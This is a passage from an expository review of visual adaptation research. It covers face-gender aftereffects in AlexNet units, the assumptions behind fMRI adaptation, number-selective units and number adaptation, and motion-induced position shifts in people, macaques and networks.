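People judge the neutral face as more female after a male adapter and more male after a female one. The difference F − M shifts in the same direction as their judgments in both cases. Unit M does so only after the male adapter, when its response falls as it would for a more female face. Its response does not change after the female adapter. Suppression causes the same fall in any unit that the adapter has driven, whether or not the unit is related to gender.

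Unit G meets a stricter standard because its response is perception-like on its own, without a classifier. Its response to the same face rises after one adapter and falls after the other, matching the directions people report, and its own suppression could not have caused the rise. After the male adapter, it responds to the neutral face as it originally did to a face at 0.59.

The strongly selective units in AlexNet's deeper layers are the best candidates for units like G, because they respond more after the opposite adapter. But Vinken and colleagues averaged that increase over all the faces, so it does not show how each unit responds to the neutral (50%) face. An experimenter could check this by plotting every unit's response to that face after each of the two opposite adapters. The neutral adapter would be a control, since it should not push the response toward either gender.

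Finding a shifted peak does not replace this check. The direction of a peak's shift does not determine the direction of the aftereffect, which, as Jin and colleagues stress, also depends on how much the responses of the other neurons have changed. A unit's peak can move toward the adapter while its response to the test image stays the same, and a unit like G can be perception-like while its peak stays at the female end of the series.

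## Does adaptation reveal what a unit or neuron is tuned to?

Inferring a neuron's tuning from adaptation assumes that its adaptation is exactly as selective as its responses. If two images excite the neuron equally, a long look at one should weaken its response to both by the same amount. Human brain imaging studies that use adaptation to infer tuning depend on this assumption, but recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that it can fail.

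### fMRI adaptation

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygenation. It gives one value per voxel, typically a 3 mm cube that contains many thousands of neurons. In V1, neurons with the same preferred orientation form columns about half a millimetre wide. A voxel therefore includes neurons with many different preferred orientations, and its signal can be nearly the same for every orientation even if each neuron is sharply tuned.

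fMRI adaptation is a way around this problem. The experimenter shows one stimulus until a region's signal falls, then either repeats it or shows a different one. If the signal recovers when the stimulus changes, the usual conclusion is that the region's neurons distinguish the two stimuli. If it stays low, the conclusion is that the same neurons respond to both.

Suppose two regions have 100 neurons each. In region 1, half the neurons respond only to image A and the other half only to image B, each with a response of 10. In region 2, every neuron responds to both images with a response of 5. Adaptation halves the response of any neuron that the adapter excited.

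| | A alone | B alone | A after A | B after A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Region 1 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Region 2 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Without an adapter, the regions look identical. After adaptation to A, the signal for B recovers only in region 1, which correctly indicates that only the neurons there respond differently to A and B. But if the responses of the neurons in region 2 fell to 2.5 when A was repeated and only to 4 when B followed A, the signal for B would be 400. The experimenter would see a partial recovery and wrongly conclude that these neurons also respond differently to A and B.

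### A check in single neurons

Sawamura, Orban and Vogels (2006), in *Selectivity of Neuronal Adaptation Does Not Match Response Selectivity*, tested the assumption by recording from single neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area that also shows fMRI adaptation. They compared three kinds of sequence:

- **The same image twice.** The neuron responded less the second time.
- **An image that did not excite the neuron, then one that did.** The response to the effective image did not change.
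- **Two different images that excited the neuron about equally.** The response to the second image fell, but by less than when an image repeated.

The neuron responded equally to the two images, but its adaptation distinguished between them, which contradicts the assumption. Because adaptation was more selective than the responses, fMRI adaptation would make such neurons look more finely tuned than they are, as in the altered version of region 2.

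De Baene (2008), in *Experience-Related Effects on the Response Selectivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, found a similar mismatch. A neuron adapted less as the test shape became less similar to the adapter, and the strength of its responses could not fully explain this. De Baene concluded that adaptation occurs in the recorded neuron's inputs, at or before the synapses onto it.

Recordings from MT, an area specialized for motion, give the method more support. *Testing the assumptions underlying fMRI adaptation* reports that the drop in response with repetition was related to a neuron's selectivity for direction, as the method requires. However, many neurons and recording sites responded more after adaptation, and a region's fMRI signal would combine these increases with the decreases. Strong adaptation also typically narrowed the tuning curves, so the procedure changed the tuning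 it was meant to measure.

### Adaptation inherited from V1

If adaptation can arise in a neuron's inputs, it may arise several areas earlier. In *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex*, Larsson and Harrison (2015) looked for its origin by moving the test stimulus away from the adapted location. A V1 neuron responds to a small part of the visual field, and neurons in later areas respond to larger parts. Adaptation that a later area inherits from V1 should therefore disappear when the stimulus moves a short distance, while adaptation that starts in the later area should extend further.

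The fMRI data came from nine people. Each trial showed 24 small adapter patches of moving dots or stripes for 4 seconds, then a blank for half a second, then test patches for 1 second. The test patterns moved in the same direction as the adapters or in the opposite direction, and the test patches were either in the same places as the adapters or displaced by up to 0.83 of a patch's width. Throughout, participants counted letters at the centre of the screen, which kept their attention off the patches. Direction-selective adaptation at each displacement was measured as the response to the opposite direction minus the response to the same direction.

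For moving dots, Larsson and Harrison estimated the spatial extent of adaptation at 1.03 patch widths in V1 and 1.78 in MT. No other later area differed significantly from V1. The amount of adaptation in V1 accounted for 45% to 76% of the variation in each later area. Larsson and Harrison concluded that most later areas inherit their adaptation from V1 and that MT adds some of its own.

V4 neurons are generally not selective for direction of motion, yet V4 showed direction-selective adaptation to the dots. *Neurons in macaque area V4 acquire directional tuning after adaptation* (2005) reports single-neuron recordings in which V4 neurons with no direction selectivity became selective after the animal had watched motion. An adapt-then-test procedure would therefore attribute to V4 a selectivity that its neurons lack before adaptation.

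The evidence that adaptation originates in V1 is uneven, though. With drifting stripes, adaptation hardly changed with distance in either V1 or MT, so the method could not locate the source of the adaptation. A third version used flickering stripes to test orientation. The overall effect of orientation in V1 was not significant, but the effect was significant when the test patches were in the same places as the adapter. Failing to find a difference in spatial extent between two areas is also weaker evidence than showing that they match. Larsson and Harrison accept that fMRI is too noisy to rule out small amounts of additional adaptation in later areas.

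### Adaptation that V1 cannot explain

Larsson and Harrison suggest that inherited adaptation explains the result of Sawamura and colleagues. Two objects can excite a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex equally while their edges excite different neurons in V1. If the inferior temporal neuron mostly inherits its adaptation from V1, it will adapt as selectively as V1 does.

That cannot be the whole explanation. In *Within- and between-hemifield generalization of repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex* (2021), macaque neurons adapted more to a repeated image than to a changed one even when the adapter and test image were up to 18 degrees of visual angle apart, much further than a V1 neuron's receptive field extends. The paper attributes at least part of the effect to short-term changes in connections within the inferior temporal cortex, or to feedback from later areas.

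It also found stimulus-selective adaptation when the adapter had not measurably excited the recorded neuron. In the earlier experiment, an ineffective image left the next response unchanged, but the adapter and test were different images, whereas here they were the same image in different places. Adaptation therefore seems to depend on whether the two stimuli share inputs, rather than on whether the neuron fired.

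In *Probing the Mechanisms of Repetition Suppression in Inferior Temporal Cortex with Optogenetics*, Fabbrini, Van den Haute and colleagues (2019) stimulated neurons with light to test directly how much a neuron's own firing contributes to repetition suppression. In some neurons, the light inhibited the response to the adapter, yet repetition suppression was as strong as usual. Driving neurons with light instead of an image reduced their next response only slightly. They concluded that a neuron's own firing contributes little or nothing to the suppression.

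Evidence from adapter duration supports the same conclusion. Kuravi and Vogels (2017), in *Effect of adapter duration on repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, lengthened the adapter from 300 to 3,000 milliseconds and found no change in suppression averaged over the test response. Suppression had not reached its limit, because showing a short adapter several times increased it. At 50 milliseconds a step, those durations are 6 and 60 steps of the intrinsic suppression rule. With the AlexNet settings and 10 blank steps, the rule would reduce a single unit's response by 9% after the short adapter and by 27% after the long one. The rule can imitate the selectivity of adaptation in this area, but it probably does so by the wrong mechanism.

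### A comparison with pattern classification

Researchers can also check fMRI adaptation against pattern classification, which does not depend on adaptation. A program learns to tell two stimuli apart from the pattern of activity across many voxels. This works because the mix of neurons differs slightly from voxel to voxel, which gives each voxel a small bias toward one stimulus.

Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues (2010), in *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis*, tested three people with both methods. For adaptation, participants saw a high-contrast grating for 30 seconds, with 4.5-second top-ups, followed by a faint test grating of the same or another orientation. For classification, they saw the two gratings in separate 15-second blocks. When the gratings were 90 degrees apart, the two measures of selectivity correlated at 0.85 across eight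 visual areas.

This correlation supports using fMRI adaptation as a rough guide to which areas are selective for orientation. It helps most with an area such as V3, where adaptation alone could result from reduced input from V1. The classifier could also distinguish the orientations from V3's responses without any adaptation. However, the correlation is based on only eight averages from three people, and Sapountzis and colleagues expect that a shorter adapter or a stronger test grating might weaken it.

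Adaptation was also less sensitive than classification. It failed to distinguish gratings 50 degrees apart in one of the three participants and gratings 25 degrees apart in all three, whereas classification still worked at 25 degrees. So fMRI adaptation can suggest a distinction that is absent from the neurons' responses or miss one that is present.

### Upright and inverted faces

Larsson and Harrison's explanation predicts that adaptation in later areas follows low-level features such as edges. *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* (Gilaie-Dotan, Gelbard-Sagiv and Malach, 2010) reports a case where it followed perception instead. People find upside-down faces harder to tell apart than upright ones, even though turning two pictures upside down doesn't change the physical difference between them.

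Twelve people saw blocks of faces in the scanner. The faces in a block were identical, entirely different, or blends one third or two thirds of the way from one face toward others. In the fusiform face area, the signal for upright faces recovered fully from adaptation with the one-third blends. For inverted faces, recovery was statistically significant only with the two-thirds blends, and the signal was still lower than for entirely different faces.

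Tests outside the scanner showed a similar pattern. Participants noticed a difference between upright faces on 90% of trials at a 35% blend, but needed a blend of about 67% to do as well with inverted faces. The fMRI signal and the perceived difference correlated at 0.82, based on averages for two halves of the group.

V1's adaptation to edges should have been about the same for upright and inverted faces, so it does not easily explain this result. But Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not establish how finely individual neurons are tuned. Participants were also judging in the scanner whether each face matched the last one, so noticing a change might itself have raised the signal. The researchers reply that the inverted faces were harder to judge and probably demanded more attention, yet produced less recovery. This reply addresses the effect of general effort better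 than the effect of noticing a change.

Adaptation did not match perception in the lateral occipital area, which responds to objects in general. The signal there recovered at one third for inverted faces too, even though people often missed differences of that size.

### What determines the result in a network

An experimenter working with a network like AlexNet chooses the suppression rule and can read the weights, which fully determine the result for a given set of images. In a brain, the experimenter doesn't know the mechanism of adaptation or most of the connections.

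Suppose a unit responds equally to images A and B. Write *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the responses of its input *i* to the two images, and *w*ᵢ for that input's weight. After adaptation to A, intrinsic suppression subtracts a share *k* of *a*ᵢ from the input's next response, without taking it below zero. With the AlexNet settings, 100 adapter steps and 10 blank steps, *k* is 0.27. The unit's drive then falls by:

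- Σ *w*ᵢ × *k* *a*ᵢ if the test image is A
- Σ *w*ᵢ × min(*k* *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) if the test image is B

The unit's own state subtracts the same amount in both cases, so it cancels in the comparison. As long as the unit stays active, that leaves:

extra suppression for a repeat = Σ *w*ᵢ × max(*k* *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, 0)

An input contributes to this sum only if its response to B is less than 27% of its response to A. Smaller differences between the inputs therefore don't affect the test. This cut-off comes from the rule, not from what the network learned.

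An invented unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table leaves out the unit's own suppression. The divisive rule reduces input 1 by 40% and input 2 by 20%, because the adapter, image A, excited input 1 twice as strongly as input 2.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, no adapter | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B, no adapter | 4 | 8 | 12 |
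| A after A, subtractive | 5.84 | 2.92 | 8.76 |
| B after A, subtractive | 1.84 | 6.92 | 8.76 |
| A after A, divisive | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| B after A, divisive | 2.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |

With subtraction, the unit adapts equally to both images, so an experimenter would conclude that it does not distinguish them. With division, it shows stimulus-specific suppression. The weights and original tuning are the same in both cases, so neither result reflects the unit's tuning alone.

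### Does the test add anything to the activations?

One could therefore object that if the activations, the weights and the rule determine the result, the experimenter could calculate it in advance, so the test adds nothing.

The objection is correct about the network as a whole but not about the unit's own activations. An adaptation test can show whether two images affect a unit through the same earlier units, as in the three-unit example, while equal responses to the images do not show this.

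The activations in the layer below don't show whether two images drive a unit through the same inputs either, unless the experimenter also takes the weights into account. Suppose images A and B each excite 100 units in that layer but share only 10 of them, so their activation patterns are very different. If those 10 units respond equally to both images and are the only ones with a nonzero weight to the unit of interest, both images drive it through the same inputs, and adaptation to A will weaken its responses to A and B equally. The adaptation test counts each input by its effect on the unit, and when every layer has adaptation states, it does this for the whole pathway at once.

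Vinken and colleagues found extra suppression in AlexNet's fully connected layers for pairs of photographs that excited a unit equally. On this reading, the extra suppression means that the two photographs activated the unit through partly different earlier units, not that the unit preferred one of them.

A null result is harder to interpret because the inputs may differ by too little to pass the cut-off, as in the table, or contributions from positive and negative weights may cancel. The sum can also be negative if inputs excited only by A inhibit the unit. The unit then responds more to A than to B after adaptation to A.

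Researchers can also use a network to test the methods they use on brains. For example, an experimenter could give adaptation states only to AlexNet's first layer, move the test patches away from the adapter as Larsson and Harrison did, and check whether the spatial extent of adaptation in later layers matches that in the first layer. The experimenter would know where the adaptation originated, which is never the case with fMRI.

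### Silencing earlier units

Silencing earlier units gives similar information without an assumed adaptation rule, so there is no α, β or number of time steps to choose. The experimenter sets an earlier unit's activation to zero and measures how much the later unit's response to each image falls. In the two-input example, silencing input 1 lowers the response to A by 8 and the response to B by 4, while silencing input 2 lowers them by 4 and 8. This shows the partly separate routes that subtractive adaptation missed.

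Silencing units one at a time takes a separate run for each, and it can miss an effect that appears only when several units are silenced together. Silencing them in groups requires deciding which ones belong together. Adaptation makes this selection automatically, because it weakens each earlier unit according to how strongly the adapter excited it. The nearest equivalent with silencing is to silence every earlier unit that responds to A above a chosen level and then present B. If the tested unit still responds to B, then B can drive it through other earlier units.

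Silencing units is better for studying the network alone, because the result does not depend on an invented form of adaptation. An adapter is more useful for comparisons with animals, because a researcher can show a monkey the same images but cannot switch off its earlier neurons one by one. That comparison depends on how well the suppression rule matches adaptation in the brain, and the results of Fabbrini and colleagues suggest that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex do not follow the rule used in AlexNet.

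## Number-selective units and adaptation to number

People can judge roughly how many dots are in a picture without counting them. Some vision scientists infer from aftereffects that the visual system has detectors for number, as it has for orientation. Others have reported units selective for number in networks trained only to recognize objects. Critics have challenged both claims by arguing that a response that seems to depend on number may depend on something that changes along with it, such as the amount of contrast in the picture.

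### A test for number-selective units

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to name the objects in 1.2 million photographs. They then removed the naming layers and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of dots and other simple shapes. The pictures came in three sets, each with seven pictures for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30. The first set had dots of random size and spacing, the second kept total dot area and density constant, and the third used mixed shapes spread over a region of constant size.

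For each unit in the last remaining layer, an analysis of variance compared the differences between groups of pictures with the variation within each group. A unit counted as number-selective if it met three conditions:

- The number of items had a significant effect on its response (*p* < 0.01).
- The choice of picture set had no significant effect.
- The effect of number did not differ significantly between the sets.

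Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) were number-selective. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, and many more preferred 1 (1,110 units) than 30 (133 units). The tuning curves were wider for larger numbers but about equally wide on a logarithmic scale, as they are for neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small additional network to judge, from the selective units alone, whether two pictures had the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

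### More pictures, fewer selective units

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more pictures for each combination of number and set. Only about 2% of the units passed with 20 pictures instead of seven, and none passed with 80. When they ran the original seven-picture test on a network with random weights, 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network.

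Zhang and Wu rightly blame a sample that was too small for so many units, but false positives for number are not the main problem. A unit that responds at random has a 1% chance of meeting the first condition and a 99% chance of meeting each of the others, so about 370 of the 37,632 units would pass by chance. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. The rate for random units also stays the same however many pictures the experimenter uses, so chance cannot explain why the number of selective units would fall to zero as pictures are added.

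The second and third conditions can explain this. They require the experimenter to find no effect, which is easy with few pictures and hard with many. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two of the sets by 0.15 standard deviations. With seven pictures per combination, each set has 112 pictures, and the difference is 1.1 standard errors, which is far from significant. With 80 per combination, the difference is 3.8 standard errors, and the unit fails even though its response to number has not changed.

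The disappearance of selective units therefore shows that almost every unit responds to some difference between the picture sets other than number. Number may also affect these units, but the result still undermines the original claim, because a number detector is supposed to ignore such other differences.

A network can pass the test with large samples. When Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to report the number of dots, 68.4% of its units were selective, and about 60% were still selective when tested with 100 pictures per combination. But those pictures resembled the training pictures. When the dots varied 50% more in size, the network's accuracy was still 95% for a single dot but only 36% for 30 dots.

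Researchers disagree about what to conclude from number tuning in untrained networks. Zhang and Wu consider it absurd that a random network could have number detectors, so they take the result as proof that the test is flawed. Jang, Kim and colleagues also found number tuning after shuffling AlexNet's weights, but they suggest that a number sense might arise without learning (*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, 2020).

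The latest comparison suggests that counting number-selective units misses much of what training does. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 7.7% of the conv5 units in an untrained AlexNet passed the test for number selectivity, against 5.7% after training on photographs. A linear classifier could tell which of two displays had more dots about 85% of the time from either network. The networks differed on the harder task of identifying which display had the larger proportion of white dots when the other had more white dots in total. Accuracy was 49.9% (chance) for the untrained network and 60.6% for the trained one. Across 12 network designs, training also made the activity patterns for number and proportion more distinct.

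### Number without selective units

The dot displays may also have been a poor test, since the photographs used to train the networks looked nothing like them. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, therefore used computer-generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts, for training and testing. They trained one network to name the objects, one to report how many there were and one to do both, and tested the units with 1,000 pictures for each number of objects.

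Only 0.39% of units in the object network, 0.05% in the number network and 0.19% in the combined network were number-selective. All three figures are below the roughly 1% expected from units that respond at random, which again suggests that the test mostly detects sensitivity to other things. The selective units in the number network all preferred either 28 or 30 objects.

Yet the two networks trained on number did well, scoring 0.57 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.06. These scores cover three sets of pictures, one of which showed objects absent from training. The networks must have represented number in the combined activity of units that also respond to other properties. In an earlier experiment cited by Brandes and colleagues, leaving out the number-selective units of an object-trained network improved the decoding of number. A network can therefore distinguish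 numbers without number-selective units, and it doesn't necessarily rely on such units when it has them.

### Adaptation to number in people

Burr and Ross described the best-known demonstration of number adaptation in 2008. The viewer stares for 30 seconds at a point between two patches of dots, about 200 on the left and 10 on the right. Two patches of about 30 dots each then replace them, and the left one seems to have far fewer dots than the right. In the original experiments, adapting to 400 dots made a patch of 100 look like about 30, though later estimates of the effect are smaller. Burr and Ross varied the size of the dots and made half of them black and half white, so that total area and brightness could not explain the result. They concluded that people see number directly, as they see colour.

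Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024), in *Number adaptation*, offer a different explanation, which they call the "old news" hypothesis. The visual system tends to filter out things that have not changed. If it treats some test dots as ones that were already there, it filters them out, and the viewer sees fewer dots. After a dense adapter, there are more places where a test dot can be treated as old. On this account, the visual system adapts to individual dots, and the number of dots in the adapter matters only because it affects how many test dots are treated as old.

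Because filtering can only remove dots, the hypothesis predicts that adapting to a few dots will never make a later patch look more numerous, whereas adaptation of number detectors should shift perceived number in both directions. If the adapter and test have the same number of dots, filtering should make the test look less numerous, while adaptation of number detectors should leave its perceived number unchanged.

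Yousif and colleagues tested both predictions on 20 people, who adapted to a patch of dots on one side and then judged which of two patches had more dots. After adapting to a small number, they chose the adapted side 54% of the time, not distinguishable from chance. After adapting to a medium number, about the same as in the test, they chose the other side 73% of the time.

The second result is stronger than the first, which is a null result with a Bayes factor of 0.37. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour an effect over no effect. Yousif and colleagues treat values below 0.33 as substantial evidence for no effect, so by their own standard the first result is inconclusive.

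In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues varied how much the adapter and test dots overlapped. When every test dot on one side fell where an adapter dot had been, and none did on the other side, people judged the overlapping side less numerous on 59% of trials. The effect was weaker with a 400-millisecond gap after the adapter. In a further experiment with moving dots, there was no adaptation on average, but many participants showed an effect in one direction and about as many in the other, so the researchers advise caution.

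### The replies

Burr, Anobile and Arrighi (2024) argue in a first reply, also titled *Number adaptation*, that such effects are real but far too small to explain the aftereffect. Two experiments in another reply, *Refreshing The Conversation About Adaptation And Perceived Numerosity* (2025), support the critics' prediction about neutral adapters. But because adaptation accumulates, the paper questions whether the explanation lies in specific dots. The critics defend their view against both replies in *Seven reasons to (still) doubt the existence of number adaptation*.

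Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, tested adaptation to small numbers of dots more thoroughly. Thirty people adapted for 5 seconds to a patch of 6 or 24 dots. After a 1-second blank, a 12-dot patch appeared in the same place, with a comparison patch elsewhere. To look equal to the 12-dot patch, the comparison patch needed 11.9 dots without an adapter, 9.9 after 24 dots and 12.8 after 6. The increase after 6 dots was less than one dot, but 24 of the 30 participants showed it.

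To check that participants had not only changed how they answered, Benedetto and colleagues also asked whether they were confident in each answer. Confidence should be lowest when two patches look equal, and in earlier experiments this low point did not shift when people deliberately biased their answers. In this experiment, the points of lowest confidence and slowest response both moved in the same direction as the judgements. This is good evidence that the low adapter changes what people see, and it contradicts the claim that number aftereffects go in only one direction.

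Motion is also a problem for the old-news account, at least in its original form. *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (Burr, 2026) presents a demonstration in which the adapter and test dots wander at random and the aftereffect persists, although no test dot has a fixed counterpart in the adapter. *Feature-selective adaptation of numerosity perception* (Caponi, Castaldi and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving adapters worked as well on still dots as on moving ones. But the aftereffect was weaker when the adapter and test items differed in colour, shape or luminance, and it weakened further the more they differed according to a model of V1. These differences should not affect a detector that responds only to number.

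An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. A person judges the number of dots in a 12-dot test display after adapting to 6, 12 or 24 dots. In the first version, three groups of neurons prefer 6, 12 and 24 dots and respond to the test with strengths 5, 10 and 5. Perceived number is the average of the preferred numbers, weighted by response and taken on a logarithmic scale. Adapting to a number reduces the response of the group that prefers it by 40%.

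The second version has no number-selective neurons. Perceived number is proportional to the total response to the dots, and a test dot produces a 27% weaker response if it falls near an adapter dot. Depending on the adapter, 10%, 20% or 40% of the test dots fall near an adapter dot.

| Adapter | Perceived number, tuned groups | Perceived number, total response | Human reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
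| 6 dots | 13.0 | 11.7 | More |
| 12 dots | 12.0 | 11.4 | Fewer |
| 24 dots | 11.1 | 10.7 | Fewer |

The human reports for 6 and 24 dots come from Benedetto and colleagues. The middle row is based on Yousif and colleagues' finding that an adapter that matches the test makes the test look less numerous. Only tuned groups produce the increase after 6 dots, and only a loss of total response produces the decrease after 12. A visual system with both tuned groups and a loss of total response would produce all three human reports if each effect were about the right size.

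### Where the brain adapts

Brain imaging supports a mixture of this kind. Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses*, scanned eight people with high-resolution fMRI while they watched displays of one to seven dots. An adapter of either 1 or 20 dots preceded each display. In V1 and other early visual areas, the response grows with the number of dots, mainly because more dots add contrast.

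The response grew less steeply with number after the 20-dot adapter than after the 1-dot adapter. The difference was present in V1 and became proportionally larger in later areas. During the scan, participants only watched for dots that changed from black to white and did not judge number.

A number aftereffect can therefore begin in neurons that respond to contrast, and later areas may inherit it. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adapting to stripes, which have no countable items, changed the perceived number of dots when the spacing of the stripes matched the dot display. But they do not think early adaptation explains everything. For example, joining pairs of dots with lines makes a display look less numerous, and early responses do not show this effect.

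In an earlier analysis of the same scans, *Adaptation to visual numerosity changes neural numerosity selectivity*, Tsouli, Cai and colleagues (2021) looked at areas tuned to number. They found that the adapters shifted the preferred numbers of neural populations in these areas, mostly toward the adapter. As with orientation, such shifts would push perceived number away from the adapter if later stages did not adjust for them.

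The evidence that these populations are tuned to number comes from their responses to one to seven dots, not from the adapters. Adaptation shows that the tuning can change, but not that the change starts in these populations. The scans could not show where it starts either. Zhang and colleagues looked for correlations between adaptation in the early areas and in the tuned ones, but they found few, and most of those did not survive correction for multiple tests. With eight participants, the study had little power to detect any.

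### A recurrent model of number

Verma and Sengupta (2023), in *Emergence of behavioral phenomena and adaptation effects in human numerosity decoder*, propose a model in which adaptation changes the strength of inhibition between neurons. It has 64 neurons, each of which excites itself and inhibits all the others:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −λ*x*ᵢ + *e* *F*(*x*ᵢ) − *q* Σ *F*(*x*ⱼ) + *I*ᵢ + noise

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, λ is its rate of decay, and the sum runs over all the other neurons. *F*(*x*) is *x*/(1 + *x*) for positive *x* and zero otherwise, so a neuron's influence levels off as its activation grows. The strength of self-excitation, *e*, is fixed at 2.2, while the strength of inhibition, *q*, can vary from 0.01 to 0.15. (Verma and Sengupta write α and β for *e* and *q*.) To represent five dots, the experimenter sets the input *I* to 1 in five neurons for 100 time steps and lets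 the network settle. The average activation of all 64 neurons represents the number.

Average activation can represent the number of dots only where it rises with that number, and no single strength of inhibition (*q*) makes it rise across the whole range. It rises only from 1 to 4 dots with strong inhibition (*q* = 0.15), from 5 to 17 with medium inhibition (*q* = 0.04), and from 21 to 50 with weak inhibition (*q* = 0.01). For each strength, Verma and Sengupta fitted a straight line to the rising part and used it to convert activation back into a number. For example, five dots at *q* = 0.15 gave an average activation of 0.53, which the line converts to 4.82.

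They suggest that a network adapted to a certain range of numbers has inhibition suited to that range. If the range changed suddenly, the inhibition would be unsuited to the new range for a while. This fits reports that people are slower and less accurate just after the range changes.

However, the model doesn't reproduce the direction of the aftereffect. After the network adapts to numbers from 6 to 17, its estimate for 30 is about 20, whereas people overestimate the number of dots after adapting to a smaller number. Verma and Sengupta acknowledge that the model also fails to show the underestimation that people report after adapting to a larger number. They compared results at different fixed settings and did not simulate adaptation over time.

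All 64 neurons in the model have the same pattern of connections, and none is tuned to a particular number, yet changing one shared setting changes the number the network outputs. A shift in perceived number after adaptation is therefore not enough to show that a system contains number-selective neurons.

### What a test on a trained network would need

No published study appears to have tested adaptation in the number-selective units of a network trained on images. The studies of such units used static networks, in which an adapter has no effect, and the recurrent model receives a count of active inputs rather than an image. AlexNet with intrinsic suppression would be a natural starting point, because researchers have already measured its number-selective units and its aftereffects for faces and tilt.

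The experimenter should select units by how strongly number and picture set affect their responses, rather than by whether those effects are statistically significant. For example, number could be required to account for at least half of the variation in a unit's response and picture set for less than a twentieth, with a second batch of pictures to confirm the choice. Adding pictures would then make the estimates more precise without automatically disqualifying units. The experimenter should also run the same selection and adaptation test on an untrained network.

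**Measuring the aftereffect.** Before adaptation, a decoder would learn to estimate number from a layer's activations. It would then stay fixed. The adapters should have 6, 12 and 24 dots and the test 12, to allow comparison with the human results. A decrease in the estimate after 24 dots would be the least informative result, because intrinsic suppression weakens a unit's response to a dot that falls where an earlier dot was. The network therefore has a mechanism very like "old news" built in. An increase in the estimate after 6 dots, relative to the unadapted estimate, would be harder to explain that way.

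Controls could help rule out simpler causes of the aftereffect. Presenting dots in new positions and colours would reduce adaptation to individual items. Testing stripes with the same contrast and spacing as the dots would show whether the aftereffect requires countable items. Adding adaptation states to one layer at a time would show where the aftereffect begins.

If a unit that prefers 24 dots adapts as perception does, its response to 12 dots should rise after the 6-dot adapter and fall after the 24-dot one. The experimenter should also train a second decoder without the number-selective units and repeat the test. If the aftereffect is just as large, the layer represents number well enough without those units, and the aftereffect is not evidence that the network has number detectors.

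## Testing networks that have no built-in adaptation

AlexNet adapts only because Vinken and colleagues added an adaptation rule to it. Some other networks take in earlier frames, so training might have given them aftereffects that nobody designed. Yakubovskaya and colleagues looked for one such effect, a shift in an object's apparent position after exposure to motion. They found it in people and macaques but hardly at all in networks.

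### The motion aftereffect

After a person watches something move in one direction, a stationary object appears to move in the opposite direction. This is called the motion aftereffect. *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans* (Turi and Burr, 2012) quotes an early observer, Addams, who looked from a waterfall to the rocks beside it and "saw the rocky surface as if in motion upwards".

The usual explanation is similar to the one for the tilt aftereffect. In the motion area MT, stationary rocks drive the neurons that prefer upward motion and those that prefer downward motion about equally. After a long look at falling water, the downward group responds less, so the combined response favors upward motion.

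The adapter can be very short. In *Perceptual and neural consequences of rapid motion adaptation*, Glasser, Tsui and colleagues (2011) showed seven people a grating that drifted for 67 milliseconds. The participants could not identify its direction better than chance, yet they consistently reported that a stationary grating shown immediately afterward was moving the opposite way. Expectation could not explain these reports, because the participants did not know which way the adapter had moved. In a further experiment, 25 milliseconds of motion was enough to produce the effect. In macaques, brief motion also left MT neurons with direction-selective responses to stationary patterns.

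### The shift in position

Motion adaptation also makes a stationary object appear displaced in the direction of the motion aftereffect. This displacement occurs even without the aftereffect. McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues (2002), in *Motion adaptation distorts perceived visual position*, used test stripes at right angles to the adapting stripes, which produces no motion aftereffect, and the object's apparent position still shifted by a similar amount. Changing the contrast or spacing of the stripes between adapter and test did not affect the displacement either, although such changes greatly weaken the motion aftereffect.

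Turi and Burr used eye movements to separate the motion aftereffect from the displacement. Seven people adapted to drifting gratings for 60 seconds and then, in some conditions, moved their gaze 12 degrees before the test. The motion aftereffect occurred only if the test fell on the same part of the retina as the adapter. The displacement also occurred when the test was at the same place on the screen as the adapter but fell on a different part of the retina. This suggests that the displacement arises at a later stage of processing than the aftereffect.

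A network could therefore have a motion aftereffect in its early layers without any shift in the positions that its later layers encode, and a test of position alone would miss the aftereffect.

### Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex

Yakubovskaya and colleagues used 40 greyscale pictures, each showing one of eight objects, such as a bear, a car or a chair, against an unrelated natural background. In the online experiment, 22 people adapted to rightward motion, 22 to leftward motion, and 35 located the objects without an adapter.

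The recordings came from electrode arrays in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. In each adaptation trial, the adapter, a pattern of drifting stripes, appeared for 3 seconds. The screen then went blank for 300 milliseconds before a picture appeared for 100 milliseconds. The position decoder used the responses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The researchers trained it on responses to 30 of the pictures shown without an adapter, then used it to estimate the object's position in the other ten, both with and without an adapter. They repeated this with different splits of the pictures.

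People's clicks and the positions decoded from the monkeys' neurons both shifted opposite to the adapter's motion. People's clicks were 0.33 degrees further right after leftward motion than after rightward motion, and the decoded positions were 0.84 degrees further right.

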